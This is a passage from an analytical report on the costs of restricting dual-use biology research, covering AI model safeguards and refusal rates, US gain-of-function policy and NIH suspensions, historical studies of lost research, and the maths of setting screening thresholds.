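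A cumulative constraint could also block more research than today's filters do. Those filters let through many requests that contain nothing suspicious, such as a routine analysis of growth data. A cumulative constraint would have to refuse that analysis if it supplied the last missing piece of dangerous knowledge. The benchmarks contain no such cases because each task starts afresh. They also measure refusal rates for one request or task at a time, although refusals compound over a long project.

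### The models of late 2026

Anthropic continued to restrict biology in its models of November and December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Pogorelec gives a figure of 40 percent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so the classifier seems to have improved again, but its safeguards still intervene in protein design.

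Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* contains a rare comparison of one model under two sets of safeguards. On a general test of scientific research tasks, the model scored 74.6 percent as Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent as Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point gap is well within the test's margin of error, so the safeguards had little effect on performance across the sciences the test covers.

In protein design, the comparison lists a score of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable 5.2. The average loss can therefore be close to zero while the loss in one field is severe, as with a hazard-proximity rule whose targets are all in one area of biology.

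The restrictions have also spread to a less capable class of model. Claude Opus 5 has about the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8 and does not pass biology requests to a weaker model. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's. These send dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 still answers everyday health questions. If Anthropic keeps matching safeguards to capability, more of its cheaper models could come under the same restrictions as they improve. The best model freely available for this research would then improve more slowly than the best model overall.

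The OpenAI and Google models in the benchmark predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Their results don't show how often the newer models refuse legitimate biology requests, because a company can change its safeguards even when the model stays the same.

Marshall and colleagues saw such changes when they repeated their test on four models in July, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 percent of dangerous and dual-use prompts, up from 45.5 percent, apparently because Google had added a filter. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67 to 52 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80 to 68 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed.

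All four models answered almost the same share of harmless prompts as before. For Gemini, this suggests that a developer can catch many more hazardous prompts without refusing many more general questions. The harmless prompts included little practical research, so the result doesn't show that such research was equally unaffected. A virologist who chose Gemini in May because it seldom refused dual-use questions could have found many of them blocked by July.

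## What was lost when governments restricted research?

AI companies restrict science mostly by refusing requests, while governments more often withhold funding. Some government rules are old enough that researchers have measured how much work was lost. The most recent case is in the United States, which has changed its policy on one disputed kind of biology five times since 2014.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, scientists use it to learn how pathogens infect people and spread, and hope to predict changes that might occur in nature. One such change occurred in 1997, when a natural mutation in H5N1 bird flu led to a deadly outbreak in Hong Kong. The dispute is about the small part of this research that could make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

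### From three viruses to any pathogen

The first restriction was narrow. In autumn 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses better at causing disease or at spreading between mammals through respiratory droplets. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reproduces the statement from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

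In 2017 the first Trump administration let funding resume, with a health department panel to vet the riskiest experiments. The Biden administration issued new rules in 2024 that would send more studies for special review, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Critics thought all these policies failed to stop the most dangerous experiments, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) notes.

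President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went much further. It names no pathogens. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gives the order's definition, which can apply to any infectious agent or toxin. Research is covered if it could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. Ordinary medical research can produce all or nearly all of them, as these illustrative examples show:

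| Outcome | Ordinary research that could produce it |
|---|---|
| A more harmful agent | Finding which genes make one strain deadlier than another |
| An agent that defeats immunity or a vaccine | Testing whether a vaccine would work against likely mutants |
| An agent that resists treatment or escapes detection | Confirming which mutations let a bacterium survive a drug |
| A more stable or transmissible agent | Learning which mutations would help bird flu spread in mammals |
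| An agent that infects new hosts or tissues | Adapting a human virus to mice in order to test drugs |
| More susceptible hosts | Finding out how one infection weakens people's defences against another |
| An extinct agent brought back | Rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus to learn why it killed so many |

A rule based on outcomes can cover dangerous work on a microbe that nobody thought to list. But scientists have to predict an experiment's result to know whether the rule applies, whereas with a list of pathogens they can look up the microbe beforehand.

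The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter oversight, cautiously welcomed the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Several other experts warned that its vague wording could stop studies with little risk and large benefits.

### Forty suspended projects

In June 2025 NIH gave its grant holders 12 days to check their projects against the definition, and said it would not accept requests for exceptions. Its internal review picked out about 40 projects for suspension. In a letter to the White House, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged 172 more awards that might also be suspended.

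Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. All the flagged awards together make up about 1 percent or less of the tens of thousands of projects NIH supports. But about half of the suspensions were of tuberculosis research, and the disease kills more than a million people a year.

Twelve of the 22 were suspended under the third outcome, resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist through treatment or evade the immune system. Others aimed to weaken the bacterium. To confirm that a mutation causes resistance, a scientist may put it into a susceptible strain and see whether that strain survives the drug. If it does, the experiment has conferred resistance, even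 when bacteria with the same mutation are already common in patients.

NIH staff had tried to separate such cases from dangerous ones, but NIH overruled them. According to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office had asked staff at NIH's infectious disease institute to identify every project that could meet the definition. They did so, but then cut the list to the projects they judged really met it. NIH called that judgement inappropriate because, under the order, the final decision had to wait for a new oversight policy. Memoli told the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

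NIH treated every suspect project as dangerous until somebody had the authority to clear it. A reasonable argument for this is that a laboratory can restart a paused project but cannot recall an escaped pathogen.

Critics replied that NIH already had the evidence it needed. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. If the reviewers were right, NIH suspended about a quarter of the projects needlessly and could have avoided this by listening to them. All the awards had also passed peer review and complied with existing biosafety rules. ASM, the microbiologists' society, led a letter warning that the suspensions would delay treatments and diagnostic tests.

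The wording of NIH's June notice also gives the critics some support. It announced the suspension of projects "meeting the definition", a smaller group than those that might meet it.

The critics' case is weaker for any experiment that creates a new kind of resistance. Experts usually consider tuberculosis unlikely to cause a dangerous epidemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it. The second reason would not apply to a strain that resisted every drug. According to Treatment Action Group, though, the suspended studies dealt with resistance that already exists in nature.

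### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The new oversight policy appeared in July 2026, more than a year after the order. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as a change from regulating a limited list of pathogens to regulating research based on its possible consequences.

The policy document (United States Government, 2026) keeps the seven outcomes but applies them more widely. It covers work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of them, even if nobody intends it. The sixth outcome now includes making animals or plants more susceptible, while the 2025 order mentioned only people. That could cover breeding mice that can catch a human disease. The policy also bans federal funding for mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

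It sorts research into these categories:

| Category | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially result in a listed outcome | Allowed if independent reviewers find that it is not in the first category |
| Research involving countries or organisations of concern | Who does the work, and where | Prohibited |
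| Other risky international research | Could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

Work belongs in either of the first two categories only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". These include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, trade losses in an important crop, and the spread of hazardous information. For the second category, experts must expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely.

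A scientist must assess each proposal before applying for funding and confirm the result in writing. If the work might be dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. They must also write a plan to change the experiments so that no dangerous research takes place. A new national review body then has 90 days, where possible, to recommend whether the agency should fund the work. In emergencies it can decide within 30 days. Funding agencies previously reviewed such projects themselves.

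Scientists must keep assessing a project after the grant begins. If funded work comes to meet the definition of potentially dangerous research, the scientist should halt it, carry out a risk-benefit analysis and inform the agency. If it may meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Projects that have already passed independent review should also halt if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk.

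This is closer to a cumulative knowledge constraint than a single review at the start would be. A project can begin legally and become forbidden because of what it finds. A change of context could also include another laboratory's publication, much as other people's discoveries can make a system's next result unacceptable under the reachability rule. But reviewers still judge one project at a time, and nobody has to assess what the results of many projects make possible together.

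The penalties give scientists a reason to flag too many projects as dangerous. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of new life sciences grants, while a scientist who flags a harmless project risks only delay. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten equal projects. Sending one for review delays a tenth of its work for three months, so the laboratory loses the equivalent of 0.3 months of its total work. A five-year ban on the laboratory would lose it 60 months. If only this lost time matters, the laboratory should flag a project whenever it sees more than a 1 in 200 chance that staying silent would lead to a ban. Many of the projects flagged at that threshold would be harmless, and some scientists may prefer to avoid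 the subject.

The policy mostly exempts purely computational research. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a pathogen, but needs approval once a proposal includes plans to make it. The policy would therefore put very few restrictions on a research AI that works only on a computer, unless an organisation of concern was involved. A cumulative constraint on what the AI may learn would apply well before anybody planned a physical experiment.

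### What has happened since July

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that paused projects would stay paused under the policy until the agency had issued its guidance and the national review body had been set up. It gave 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the review body, but the policy itself gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another.

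In September all 40 projects were still suspended, and NIH had since halted at least several more, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. About half concerned tuberculosis. The halting of some others puzzled scientists because those projects did not use pathogens directly, but studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses.

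CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the new system is planned to start in mid-November. Even on that schedule, projects paused in July 2025 would have waited 16 months, and any that then needed independent review could wait another three. Large NIH grants often run for four or five years, so a "temporary" pause that long uses up about a third of one. NIH's argument for pausing first and judging later would have been much stronger if the pause had lasted only a few weeks.

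The health department praised the policy. ASM said that the policy defined several categories of research broadly, and that shutting this research down would hinder the response to future outbreaks. ASM's Allen Segal told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told *Science* that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

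Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results.

A review body will not remove that uncertainty, because experts can disagree about the same experiments. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that researchers had tried to use its models to plan mutations that would help bird flu adapt to mammals and spread. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, some security experts found this seriously alarming. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of it resembled ordinary virology with mutations already found in nature.

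Scientists are still trying to influence how the policy is applied. Rebecca Moritz and David Gillum, who had questioned the broad count of dual-use patents, drafted a white paper on implementation and asked laboratories for examples of unclear guidance.

Meanwhile, NIH has proposed or imposed other restrictions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft biosafety policy that would extend its post-Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA to all biohazards. The policy is also meant to reduce paperwork for low-risk research, so it could help or hinder research overall. In October, SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reported that NIH had restarted a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose. The ban goes further than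 rules against making viruses more dangerous, because it keeps the network from discovering viruses that already exist.

### How to count papers that never appeared

It is too early to measure how much research has been lost because of these policies. Counting papers before and after a restriction would not isolate its effect, because other things change at the same time. Researchers who study older restrictions therefore look for a comparison group, a similar field or group of scientists that the restriction did not affect.

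US limits on stem cell funding are a good example. In August 2001, President Bush restricted federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations to the field's founding papers to track who was building on them. They compared the change in American research with the change abroad, and compared stem cells with RNA interference, another young and growing field. If the policy had made no difference, the American share of stem cell work should have followed the same pattern as the American share of RNA interference work.

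American research output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. They could presumably find private money or use laboratories abroad more easily than other scientists.

The estimate depends on how closely stem cell research would have followed the comparison fields without the restriction. Citations also measure only how much work followed a discovery, not whether that work would have helped patients. Even so, the result suggests that a rule can cause a large loss without banning anything, since the research remained legal when funded from other sources.

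When a government restricts a field and funds it at the same time, counting research output alone can miss a loss caused by the restrictions. After the anthrax letters of 2001, two US laws tightened control over "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins that includes anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories had to register, and staff needed security clearance to handle the agents. In the same years, funding for defence against biological weapons rose sharply.

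*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola with publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select-agent rules. By two measures, the restrictions did no damage. After 2002, scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year, and more new authors entered both fields.

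However, the research funding spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. At the upper end, a budget that once produced ten papers would have produced two. Authors also left select-agent research at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

The new rules probably explain only part of the rise in cost. A sudden increase in funding can also raise it, because laboratories have to build secure facilities and train people before they publish much. Some of the money may also have paid for vaccines or secret research. The fivefold figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage from the rules than to an estimate of it.

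### Withholding results instead of money

A rule against accumulating dangerous knowledge would often keep results from scientists who could have used them. Two historical episodes resemble this more closely than a funding cut does.

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross compared inventions that were under secrecy orders with similar inventions that were not in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019).

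Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. The size of this loss is harder to establish. American patents did not routinely list the earlier patents they drew on until 1947, so the record is thin for the years when most of the orders were in force. Military contractors could also share some secret work among themselves, and much of that would not appear in patents.

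The First World War cut scientists off from published research on a much larger scale. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its partners largely lost access to each other's work, and an Allied boycott prolonged the break after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*.

"Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production" compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad before 1914 with scientists who had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but only the first lost its main source of new ideas. Simply comparing output before and after 1914 would not have isolated the effect of that loss, because the war also killed scientists and took others away from their laboratories.

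Scientists in the first group then published fewer papers in top journals than the comparison group. They also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

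In the patent data, the papers nearest to inventions were also the most likely to be highly cited, so a hazard-proximity rule would tend to withhold the kind of research whose absence did the most damage after 1914. The comparison has limits, since the war cut off whole countries while a research rule would withhold only selected results. Scientists who lose access to one paper may find a substitute in another, which was harder in 1914, when they lost journals, conferences and correspondence all at once.

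### Lost, delayed or moved elsewhere

A fall in output within a restricted field is usually larger than the lasting loss to science. Suppose that a rule leads to 100 fewer papers in one country. In this invented example, most of the work turns up elsewhere:

| What happened to the missing work | Papers |
|---|---|
| Scientists in other countries did it | 40 |
| The same scientists wrote about other subjects | 25 |
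| The same scientists did it later | 20 |
| Nobody did it | 15 |

Only 15 of the 100 papers the country lost in the field are permanently lost to the world. Each of the other rows still represents some loss, and the four studies give some idea of what it might be.

Stem cell research partly moved abroad. Furman and colleagues measured the American shortfall of 35 to 40 percent relative to other countries, so it can't be treated as a worldwide loss. The worldwide loss was smaller if foreign scientists answered the questions Americans left open, but it could have been larger if American discoveries would have helped foreign scientists too.

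The current US policy could push work abroad in the same way, since it controls only federal money and the institutions that receive it. It only encourages other institutions to comply, and according to the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research. Moving dangerous work abroad also moves its risks, possibly to a laboratory with weaker safety rules.

Moving to another subject protects a scientist's career but does little for the people the original work would have helped. If a tuberculosis researcher switches to a less controversial bacterium, the total number of papers may stay the same while fewer of them help tuberculosis patients, so measures of total output would miss the loss. Dias and colleagues found higher turnover among anthrax and Ebola authors, which suggests that some scientists do leave restricted fields, though publication records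 don't show why.

A field's yearly output can recover from a restriction without making up for the work it missed. Suppose a field would have produced 100 papers a year, but a restriction reduces this to 60 for two years before output returns to 100. The field is then 80 papers behind, and it catches up only if it later produces more than 100 a year or if other scientists do the missing work. The American rebound in stem cell research after 2003 shows that the restriction became less damaging, but a return to the expected rate would not by itself have replaced the work missed in the first years.

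A secrecy order delays the use of an invention until the order ends, and the loss depends on what the invention would have achieved in the meantime. A three-year delay may matter little for a method that competitors are about to find anyway, but if it holds back a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, 30,000 people die who would have been saved.

Lasting losses are most likely when people leave and nobody replaces them. A laboratory that loses its grant may dismiss its technicians, destroy its samples and stop training students, and allowing the research later will not bring them back. Research done by an AI would probably recover faster, because the developer could save the AI's records and resume the work years later without retraining anyone. But if the same constraint bound every capable AI system, less of the blocked work would move elsewhere.

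### The harm that these studies did not measure

None of the four studies measured how much harm the restrictions prevented, so we can't tell from them whether the loss was worth it. They counted papers, citations, authors and patents, which record research that took place but not any accidents or attacks that the rules prevented.

The benefit of a restriction is especially hard to detect when the disaster it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic laboratory accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of seeing no accident in ten years is 99.0 percent without the rule and 99.5 percent with it. Ten years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence that the rule worked, or that it was unnecessary. Yet if such an accident would kill 10 million people, the rule would save an average of 5,000 lives a year.

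Two of the four restrictions had aims other than preventing weapons or accidents. The stem cell policy was a response to moral objections to destroying embryos, and the boycott after the First World War punished scientists from the defeated countries. We can learn from these cases how science reacts to a restriction, but they offer no prevented weapon or accident to weigh against the losses. The select-agent laws and the wartime secrecy orders did aim to prevent harm. Gross could show from patents that inventions stayed out of public view, but not whether an enemy would have used them.

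The evidence on the benefits of gain-of-function research is disputed. GAO found that this research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people. It found broad agreement that the research can pose serious risks, but not on how much it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. These conclusions rest on a small literature. GAO found 11 relevant journal and book sources from 2019 to 2024, of which seven were commentaries and two were research articles.

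## How strict should the threshold be?

Whoever sets the threshold for a screen has to compare the research it blocks with the harm it prevents, even when neither is known precisely. Let L be the value lost by blocking a harmless result, and H the harm of allowing a hazardous one. If a result has a probability p of being hazardous, blocking it loses (1 − p)L on average, and allowing it loses pH. Blocking is therefore better when pH > (1 − p)L, or

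p > L / (L + H)

If H equals L, the rule blocks anything more likely than not to be hazardous. If H is 999 times L, it blocks anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hazardous. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to L, so nobody has to estimate either one separately.

H should include only harm that the block would prevent. If another laboratory is about to publish the same result, H is small however dangerous the result is. L also depends on how long the block lasts. L is smaller for a short hold for further tests than for a permanent ban, so the rule allows a short hold at a lower probability of hazard.

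### One screen, three policies

Suppose that 1 result in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a screen has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Out of a million results, it sorts them like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hazardous results | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless results | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The screen blocks about 105 harmless results for each hazard it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on H. The table below compares using the screen with allowing everything and blocking everything, with losses measured in units of L:

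| Harm of one hazard | Allow everything | Use the screen | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 50L | **5,000** | 10,249 | 999,900 |
| H = 1,000L | 100,000 | **14,999** | 999,900 |
| H = 100,000L | 10,000,000 | **509,999** | 999,900 |
| H = 1,000,000L | 100,000,000 | 5,009,999 | **999,900** |

The screen is better than allowing everything if H is more than about 105L, because the 95 hazards it stops would then do more harm than losing the 9,999 harmless results it blocks. It is better than blocking everything if H is less than about 198,000L, because the 989,901 harmless results it allows are then worth more than the harm from the 5 hazards it misses.

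Below that range, the rules should allow everything, even though the screen would catch nearly every hazard. Above it, they should block everything, because the few hazards the screen misses would do too much harm. Anthropic came close to this policy for biology when it launched Claude Fable 5.

### What a better classifier changes

For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the screen is worth using when H/L lies between

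(1 − b)/b × f/d and (1 − b)/b × (1 − f)/(1 − d)

With the base rate still at 1 in 10,000, better classifiers have wider ranges:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Worth using when H is between |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2,000L and 18,000L |
| 95% | 1% | 105L and 198,000L |
| 95% | 0.1% | 11L and 200,000L |
| 99% | 1% | 101L and 990,000L |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10L and 999,000L |

Reducing false positives mainly extends the screen's usefulness to smaller harms, while improving detection mainly extends it to larger ones. A classifier that guesses at random isn't useful against harms of any size.

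The base rate moves the range up or down but does not change the ratio between its ends, which is about 1,900 for the screen in the example. If the best estimate of H/L is near the range's geometric mean, about 4,600, it can be wrong by a factor of 40 in either direction and the screen will still be the best of the three policies.

### The trade-off curve

So far this report has treated the threshold as fixed, but a classifier's developer can usually adjust it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

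To illustrate, suppose that the hazard scores of harmless and hazardous results follow bell curves of equal width, with their centres about four standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives the 95 percent and 1 percent of the example. The best threshold depends on H:

| Harm of one hazard | Harmless results blocked | Hazards detected | Harmless blocks per hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100L | 0.08% | 80% | 10 |
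| 2,600L | 1% | 95% | 105 |
| 100,000L | 8% | 99.5% | 800 |
| 10,000,000L | 40% | 99.99% | 4,000 |

The developer should keep lowering the threshold until catching one more hazard would mean blocking more than H/L extra harmless results. At that point, the slope of the curve equals (1 − b)L/(bH).

The last column gives the average number of harmless results blocked per hazard caught, but catching additional hazards means blocking far more than that average. Moving from the second row to the third catches about 4.5 more hazards per million results but blocks about 70,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 15,600 for each additional hazard. A developer who looked only at the average of 800 would greatly underestimate how many more harmless results a stricter threshold would block.

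An adjustable threshold also makes it less likely that blocking everything is the best policy. Even at H = 10,000,000L, the best threshold in the table lets 60 percent of harmless results through. But this assumes that every hazard tends to score higher than ordinary work. If one hazard in 100 looks exactly like ordinary research, even the lowest-scoring results have about a one-in-a-million chance of being hazardous, so blocking everything is again the best policy once H exceeds about a million times L.

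### Why Youden's J cannot choose the threshold

Weidener and colleagues ranked AI models by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. J is unsuitable for choosing a threshold here because it weights a percentage point of each rate equally.

Suppose one setting detects 91 percent of hazards and blocks 1 percent of harmless results, while another detects 99 percent and blocks 9 percent. Both have a J of 0.90. If 100 out of a million results are hazards, the stricter setting catches 8 more of them and blocks about 80,000 more harmless results, or 9,999 for each additional hazard caught. The stricter setting is better if H is 100,000L and worse if H is 1,000L.

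Treating the two settings as equal therefore means assuming that H is exactly 9,999L. That number comes only from the ratio of harmless to hazardous results. If hazards became a hundred times rarer, using J would mean assuming a harm about a hundred times greater, even though a pandemic would be no worse.

### How common is hazardous research?

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. The closest real evidence comes from journals and funders that look for dual-use research, and Rappert collected many of the figures:

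| Reviewer | Screened | Flagged or referred | Refused over possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | None |
| Publisher of *Nature*, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not reported | 3 proposals | None |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not reported | 2 proposals | None (both failed on scientific merit) |
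| US biosecurity advisory board, 2005–2012 | Not reported | 6 manuscripts | None (all appeared, some after changes) |
| US health department panel, since 2017 | Not reported | 4 projects | 2, in whole or in part |

The microbiology journals screen manuscripts fairly thoroughly. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searches manuscripts for worrying terms and listed pathogens, while reviewers answer questions about possible misuse. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the US advisory board. By February 2023, the journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

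The two sets of journals refused none of 90,000 manuscripts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 30,000 on the share such editors would refuse. The assumed base rate lies between that figure and the 1 in 2,900 they flagged.

Funders review a different mix of projects. According to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), the review panel accepted two bird flu projects with changes meant to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. It rejected the parts of two others that involved enhanced pandemic pathogens. Half of the projects therefore included work the panel found unacceptable, but the funding agency had already picked out all four as unusually risky. Four projects are too few for a reliable rate, but they illustrate how a first round of screening can raise the proportion of unacceptable projects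 in the second.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a broader screen in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They ran a keyword filter on the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, and it kept 4.5 percent. A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent of those from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could alter which hosts a virus infects. It gave 23.2 percent an average score of at least 3 on one or more criteria. If those 1,000 papers are typical of the ones the filter kept, the method would flag about 1 percent of all the preprints, or 30 times the journals' rate.

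That 1 percent is closer to the share of papers a broad rule would cover than to the share that are hazardous. The same method flagged a study with a legitimate public health aim, on how bat coronaviruses spread to new hosts. The result also depends heavily on the model. The filtered papers' average score was 1.16 with the first model and 0.19 with a second. No large group of human experts has checked the scores.

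Using each figure as the base rate, with the detection rate at 95 percent and the false-positive rate at 1 percent, gives very different results:

| Source of the base rate | Base rate | Harmless blocks per hazard caught | Screen worth using when H is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints flagged by the model | 1 in 96 | 1 | 1L and 1,900L |
| Manuscripts flagged by journals | 1 in 2,900 | 31 | 31L and 57,000L |
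| The worked example | 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 105L and 198,000L |
| Upper limit on journals' refusals | 1 in 30,000 | 316 | 316L and 594,000L |

If H is between about 316L and 1,900L, the screen is worth using at all four base rates. For a harm of 100,000L, the best of the three policies is to block everything at the first two base rates and use the screen at the other two.

### What the reviewers may have missed

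The National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* notes that some people take the advisory board's six manuscripts as a sign that there is no serious problem, while others think reviewers are missing risky work. The report leaves the question open because nobody collects figures across journals on papers rejected or changed over dual-use concerns.

Many journals may not be screening manuscripts for dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7 percent of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term.

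Records are also poor elsewhere. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) identified 380 organisations involved in life science research and found some evidence of a process for managing biological risks at only 52. Even organisations with a process rarely documented it formally, and many were reluctant to share details. The casebook also found that screening quickly can conflict with catching unusual cases that fit no existing category.

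Rappert finds the low counts of flagged papers remarkable because much of the growth in US biodefence funding after 2001 went to the kind of research most likely to cause concern. Reviewers applying a strict standard would probably have flagged more.

Refusals are an even weaker guide than flags. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors may already have shared the findings at conferences or with colleagues, so refusing it prevents less harm. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that US policy since 1985 has left little room between publishing research openly and classifying it. Classification is impractical for work already done in an open laboratory, so editors have almost always published in full. This lack of alternatives, rather than an absence of hazards, may be the main reason they refused no papers.

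Experts can also reach different decisions about the same research. In late 2011 the US advisory board recommended withholding details from two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. *Biological Security* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012) records that in March 2012, after further review, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to allow one revised paper and 12 to 6 to allow the other with further changes. New information that the modified viruses were less lethal apparently influenced the decision. Under the rule, that information lowered H, so a higher probability of misuse became tolerable. One member, Michael Osterholm, thought the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation instead of weighing risks and benefits properly.

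A 2013 discovery shows the opposite kind of mistake. Researchers at California's health department withheld genetic details of a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, because they knew of no antidote. Later work showed that existing antitoxins could block the toxin. The researchers' caution was reasonable given what they knew, but a permanent ban on publication would have kept the details secret after the reason for withholding them was gone.

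A cumulative constraint would also count a harmless-looking result as hazardous if it completed a dangerous set. The base rate of hazardous results could therefore be higher than these reviews suggest, and it would depend on what researchers already knew.

### A proposal to set AI thresholds by expected harm

AI companies face the same problem when they decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and propose a common minimum. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each way of attacking, this is

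expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model.

For cyberattacks, they estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a programming interface. They compare this with a $1 billion threshold from a California law, which applies it to single incidents. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. The $68 billion estimate rests largely on the researchers' own assumptions and scales with global cybercrime losses, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

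The proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while earlier models never did. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the threshold, but with the type of interval it uses, a single success is always enough.

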